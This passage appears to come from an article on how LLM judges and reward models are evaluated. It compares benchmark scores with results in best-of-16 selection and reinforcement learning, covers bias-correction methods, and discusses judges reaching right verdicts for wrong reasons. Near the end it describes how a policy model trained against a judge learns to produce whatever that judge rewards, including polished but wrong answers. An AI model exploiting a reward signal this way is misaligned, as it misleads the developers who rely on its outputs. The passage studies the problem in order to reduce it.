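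Their reward model's results are more concerning. Besides losing eight pairs on Chat, it got only 7 of the 12 familiar-knowledge pairs in EvalBiasBench right, down from 11 before the training. It improved on the length pairs, from 7 of 17 to 14.

Newer judges show signs of a similar trade-off. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares its judge with many others, including five that also build on Qwen3-8B.

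| Judge built on Qwen3-8B | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM | 96.6% | 60.5% |
| FARE | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| RubricRM | 92.2% | 76.2% |
| RubricARM | 90.8% | 81.0% |
| RubricARROW | 90.2% | 81.1% |
| RightDiff | 89.4% | 82.6% |

The two rankings are exact opposites, which would happen once in 720 times if they were unrelated. The judges differ in training method as well as data, so the table doesn't show that resisting polish causes the losses on Chat. Some of those losses may come from labels that reward polish. Still, a developer who looked only at Chat Hard would choose the judge that scores worst on ordinary pairs.

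Zhou and colleagues measured the trade-off by varying the strength of a correction. They had a judge score an answer's overall quality and its surface quality separately, put both scores on the same scale, and calculated

adjusted score = overall quality − α × surface quality

With GPT-4 as the judge, one version of this method raised accuracy on Neighbor from 37.3% to 45.5% but lowered it on the natural pairs from 88.0% to 83.5%. When Zhou and colleagues raised α above about 0.8, accuracy fell on both the natural and the adversarial pairs. The fall on adversarial pairs is odd, because the distractors there look better, so a heavier penalty for surface quality should keep helping. The surface score probably also reflected real merits, so subtracting too much of it removed useful information. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a judge should not ignore surface quality, because people do value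 detail and fluency. That is reasonable for a judge of overall quality, but less so for one that judges only whether the answer follows the instruction.

A developer can set a limit on the correction in advance. In *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues edit only the last step of a reward model, which turns a list of numbers h representing the answer into a score, w·h + b. For a feature such as length, they find the direction C in which h changes as answers get longer. They then replace the weights w with

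w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 the score no longer depends on that direction. They choose the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs within a fixed limit.

Across five reward models, edits of this kind raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons from 52.5% to 60.8%. Further training on pairs the researchers built by rewriting answers raised it only to 54.5%, and one of the five models got slightly worse. The researchers were promoting the editing method, so they may have put less effort into tuning the alternative. Lai and colleagues had more success with training, reporting that pairs built from the biases identified in *BiasScope* reduced judges' biases.

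### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Accuracy can rise while a judge's reasons get worse. In RightDiff, a judge lists the differences between two answers and marks which ones matter. It then turns those into criteria, applies them to both answers and picks a winner. Chen and colleagues compared the judge's stated differences and criteria with reference lists prepared by a larger model. They call a verdict spuriously correct if the judge picks the right answer without evidence that matches the reference list.

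They trained one version by rewarding only correct verdicts. For another version, the final RightDiff, they multiplied the verdict's score (1 if correct, 0 if not) by a score for how well the evidence matched the list, so a correct verdict with no matching evidence earned no reward.

| Version of the judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spuriously correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
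| Rewarded for correct verdicts only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Rewarded for verdicts and evidence | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

When only the verdict counted, the RewardBench score rose by 1.2 points, but spurious verdicts almost doubled and the score on RM-Bench, which varies style separately from correctness, fell by 1.7 points. The RewardBench score alone would have suggested that the judge had improved.

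The last column has three weaknesses. A judge counts as spurious if its reasons are good but missing from the reference list. The final version was trained on much the same measure. A written explanation may also differ from what produced the verdict. The drop on RM-Bench supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on explanations.

### Picking the best of 16 answers

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to examine whether a judge's high test score means better results in use. A fairly weak model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills. For each question, the researchers scored the answer that each reward model rated highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they picked.

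The Factuality part correlated most strongly with the results. Focus and Ties correlated less, which Malik and colleagues explain by noting that none of the seven benchmarks directly measures the skills these parts test, though the skills may still be valuable. The explanation makes sense for Focus, because an answer to a mathematics problem is more likely to be wrong than to address a different problem. The training data may be another reason, because if a few thousand pairs can raise a reward model's Focus score by 20 points without improving the model much in other ways, Focus will be a poor guide to its general ability.

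A correlation of 0.87 also depends on how widely the reward models vary in quality. Malik and colleagues publish individual results for 17 of their own, including three that they trained on reversed preferences. Across all 17, the correlation between benchmark score and success at picking the best of 16 responses comes to 0.92. Without those three, it is 0.66. The benchmark clearly separates bad reward models from good ones, but it is less useful for choosing between two good ones.

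### Reinforcement learning

The same 17 reward models also supplied the rewards for 17 reinforcement learning runs. Each run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table shows six of the runs.

| Reward model's starting point and data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B RL, both collections | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
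| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data, trained too aggressively | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork data | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork data, trained for longer | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both collections | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The first three reward models differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark but produced nearly equal results. The last has the highest benchmark score and produced almost no improvement. The three bad reward models, which are not in the table, did produce worse results than the others built on Tulu. A developer can therefore use the benchmark to rule out a very poor reward model, but its ranking of the rest predicts results poorly.

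Malik and colleagues attribute the exceptions to a mismatch. A reward model works best when it comes from the same family as the model being trained and has itself been trained on similar prompts. They advise developers to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of downloading the high-scoring one. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues (2025), who found that the spread of a reward model's scores affects how well it works for training other models.

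The second and fourth rows are the most relevant to misleading pairs because they differ only in their data. The Skywork data gave a higher benchmark score but worse results in both uses. Malik and colleagues attribute the result after reinforcement learning to the difference in prompts. When picking the best of 16, the weaker factuality scores seem a likelier cause. RewardBench 2 weights its six parts equally, so a large gain on Focus can offset a loss on Factuality, even though Factuality matters more for these benchmarks. The reward model in the fifth row scored 93.7% on Focus, the highest of those that Malik and colleagues trained, but its results were among the weakest of the Tulu-based models.

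Chen and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they used judges to rank the pairs for training another model. ArmoRM, an older reward model, scores higher than RightDiff on RewardBench, at 90.4% against 86.1%. But the model trained on RightDiff's choices won 56.4% of its comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, while the one trained on ArmoRM's won 50.8%. RM-Bench ranked the two judges correctly, at 76.1% for RightDiff and 67.7% for ArmoRM. Two judges are too few to show that tests which control for style predict results better.

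### How much rare distractors matter

Park and colleagues raise the objection that misleading answers like those in their test cases may be too rare in practice for these scores to matter. They reply that training against such patterns improved the judge in general. Their ablation supports this for the erroneous-answer pairs, but hardly for the off-topic pairs.

A stronger reply is that selection makes rare answers common. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are wrong but very attractive, and that a judge always prefers them. If the judge sees one answer at a time, the problem affects 1% of cases. If it picks the best of 16, the chance that at least one such answer is in the group is

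1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 15%

So 15% of the chosen answers would be wrong in this way. Reinforcement learning can raise that share further, because the model learns to write more of whatever the judge rewards.

The experiments in *BiasReducer* suggest that the effect is real. Liu and colleagues used a reward model, before and after editing it, to pick the best of several answers and to train two small models. The edited version led to answers that were less wordy, flattered the user less, and were about as good overall. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers, and it may have biases of its own.

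The importance of a judge's score on misleading pairs therefore depends on how the judge will be used. A low Focus score may matter little when the judge compares two finished models whose answers are rarely off topic, but it is more serious when the judge chooses among many answers or supplies rewards. A developer can check for this problem by having people read a few hundred of the answers the judge ranked highest, then comparing the share that are attractive but wrong with the share among all the answers.
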